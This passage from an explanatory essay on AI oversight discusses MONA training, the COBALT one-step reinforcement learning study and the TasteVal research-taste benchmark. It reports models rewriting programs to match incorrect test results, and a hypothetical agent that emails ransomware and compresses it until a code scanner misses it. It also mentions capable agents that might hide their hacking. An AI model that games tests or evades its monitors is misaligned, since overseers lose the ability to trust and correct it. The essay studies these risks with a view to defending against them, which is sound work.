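where *V*\* is the best total the agent can still achieve from state *s*, and *Q*\* is the best it can achieve after taking action *a* there. Writing code meets this condition because, however bad the last attempt was, the model can write a correct program on the next one.

If mistakes are recoverable, a model that imitates the best single step with an error of ε per step loses at most about εT over *T* steps, ignoring constants, compared with up to εT² if they are not. With an error of 0.01 per step and ten steps, these limits are 0.1 and 1.

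Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same property in *COBALT* to train models by reinforcement learning one step at a time. They gave a model an unfinished history of attempts and rewarded only the next program it wrote. By the fourth attempt at each problem, their version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, solved 34.9% of a set of recent programming problems. Two versions of the same model that other researchers had trained over several turns solved 30.5% and 33.1%. The training data and settings differed, so these results don't show that one-step training is better, but there is no sign that it makes a model much less capable.

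COBALT based each reward on running the new program against hidden tests, so it didn't use foresight. It also didn't prevent one-step hacks. When Chen and colleagues showed the models incorrect test results, the models often changed their programs to fit those results. For the Qwen model, such cases rose from 229 before training to 855 after it. Adding incorrect test results to the training data reduced the number to 85.

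If a rewrite of the database task turns out to be slow, the agent can restore the old version the next day, but deleted payments are lost if there is no other copy. Making deletions recoverable is sometimes easier for a team than improving its forecasts. Suppose daily backups reduce the harm from −10 to −0.50, which accounts for the interruption while someone restores the data. The unexplained rewrite is then worth 0.62, slightly more than the index, and a policy of accepting informative explanations is worth 0.75. But backups help only if someone notices the missing rows before the last good copy expires.

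### When to start using MONA

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes were too low, to justify the loss of performance. Developers could instead watch for reward hacking and correct the reward whenever they found any hacking.

That approach relies on someone noticing the bad behaviour and finding a fix that doesn't ruin the agent. The developer must also be able to replace the agent before it does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues expected these conditions to fail as systems became more capable.

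Farquhar and colleagues say developers may need MONA even for a weaker system if they can't accept even rare, disguised violations of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. For example, an agent rewarded for making money through a computer might discover that it can email ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch this. But if ordinary training then penalises whatever the scanner catches, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, because it doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

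#### An agent that chooses better than experts

Since then, agents have overtaken experts at some of the work an overseer would have to judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test described each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Each of the eight tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one high-end processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the standard was the best human attempt.

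The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Having human experts score each proposed experiment before it ran might have held such a model back, and it would have been expensive. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one day of an expert's time costs about $950 at the study's rate of $119 an hour.

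However, the models did not propose anything like Move 37. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined or adapted known methods, as the human experts did. An expert could probably have understood these proposals, although understanding them is easier than ranking them.

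Another test comes close to measuring foresight. Models predicted an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results of the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61, of which about 0.21 was unavoidable because repeated experiments give different results. The best models had removed about half of the avoidable error. If the trend continues, models will have removed 90% of it by October 2030. The two trends use different scales, but they suggest that agents may learn to find good experiments by trial and error well before any overseer can reliably predict the results.

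The 2025 advice was based on the premise that agents are weak, which no longer holds for this kind of work. But TasteVal also had reliable scores, from test data that the model never saw, and an auditor with access to every transcript. The audit found no reward hacking in the final submissions from four of the strongest models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful instructions and task design. Nobody was training the models on these tasks, and training would be much more likely to find flaws in the scoring. Still, a developer with measurements this good has little reason to give up performance for MONA, even if the agent is better than any expert.

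Most research has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts had seen the scores. An outcome can most easily look better than it is when there is no clear measure of success, so MONA can help most with that kind of work. The case for using it becomes strong when the agent is more capable than its overseer, nobody can measure the outcome well and a mistake would be hard to undo.

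Waiting until then may not do much harm. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA with exact approval to train an agent that initially always hacked, and it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new agent did. A developer could therefore begin with ordinary training and switch later, although a more capable agent might hide its hacking or do damage before the switch.

### Sorting actions by what is at stake

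A team can use different policies for different actions. It could defer to outcomes in a sandbox with reliable checks, accept good explanations for changes that are easy to undo, and reserve pessimism and expert review for actions where a mistake could do lasting damage.

Suppose that data loss would be worth −10 for 5% of rewrites and −0.35 for the rest. The overseer adds the index whenever it recognises that the stakes are high, and otherwise accepts any rewrite with a convincing explanation. The average value depends on how many of the high-stakes cases it recognises:

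| High-stakes cases recognised | Informative explanations | Faulty rewrites explained equally well |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Always adding the index gives 0.60. With informative explanations, sorting is clearly better, even if the overseer misses some high-stakes cases. If the explanations carry no information, sorting is better only when the overseer recognises at least half of the high-stakes cases.

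This plan is weak because the overseer has to judge an action's stakes without being able to predict its consequences. The overseer may know that a table feeds a weekly report but not that the payroll system reads the same table. Training can make the problem worse. If risky rewrites run faster and pass as routine, they earn more reward, and the agent will propose more of them. The share of unrecognised high-stakes cases then rises above what the team measured at the start. When explanations carry no information, a share of only about 3% is enough to make the plan do worse than always adding the index.

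An overseer can sometimes limit how much harm an action can do without predicting its effects. If the rewrite can read the live tables but can write only to a separate copy, it cannot delete a payment, whatever its code contains. The overseer then has to check only the permissions, which are much easier to understand than the code. Farquhar and colleagues consider similar limits, such as preventing an agent from fully deleting a file, but warn that in the real world there are usually many ways to do the same thing. A rewrite that can't delete payments might still fill the disk and stop the database from recording new ones.
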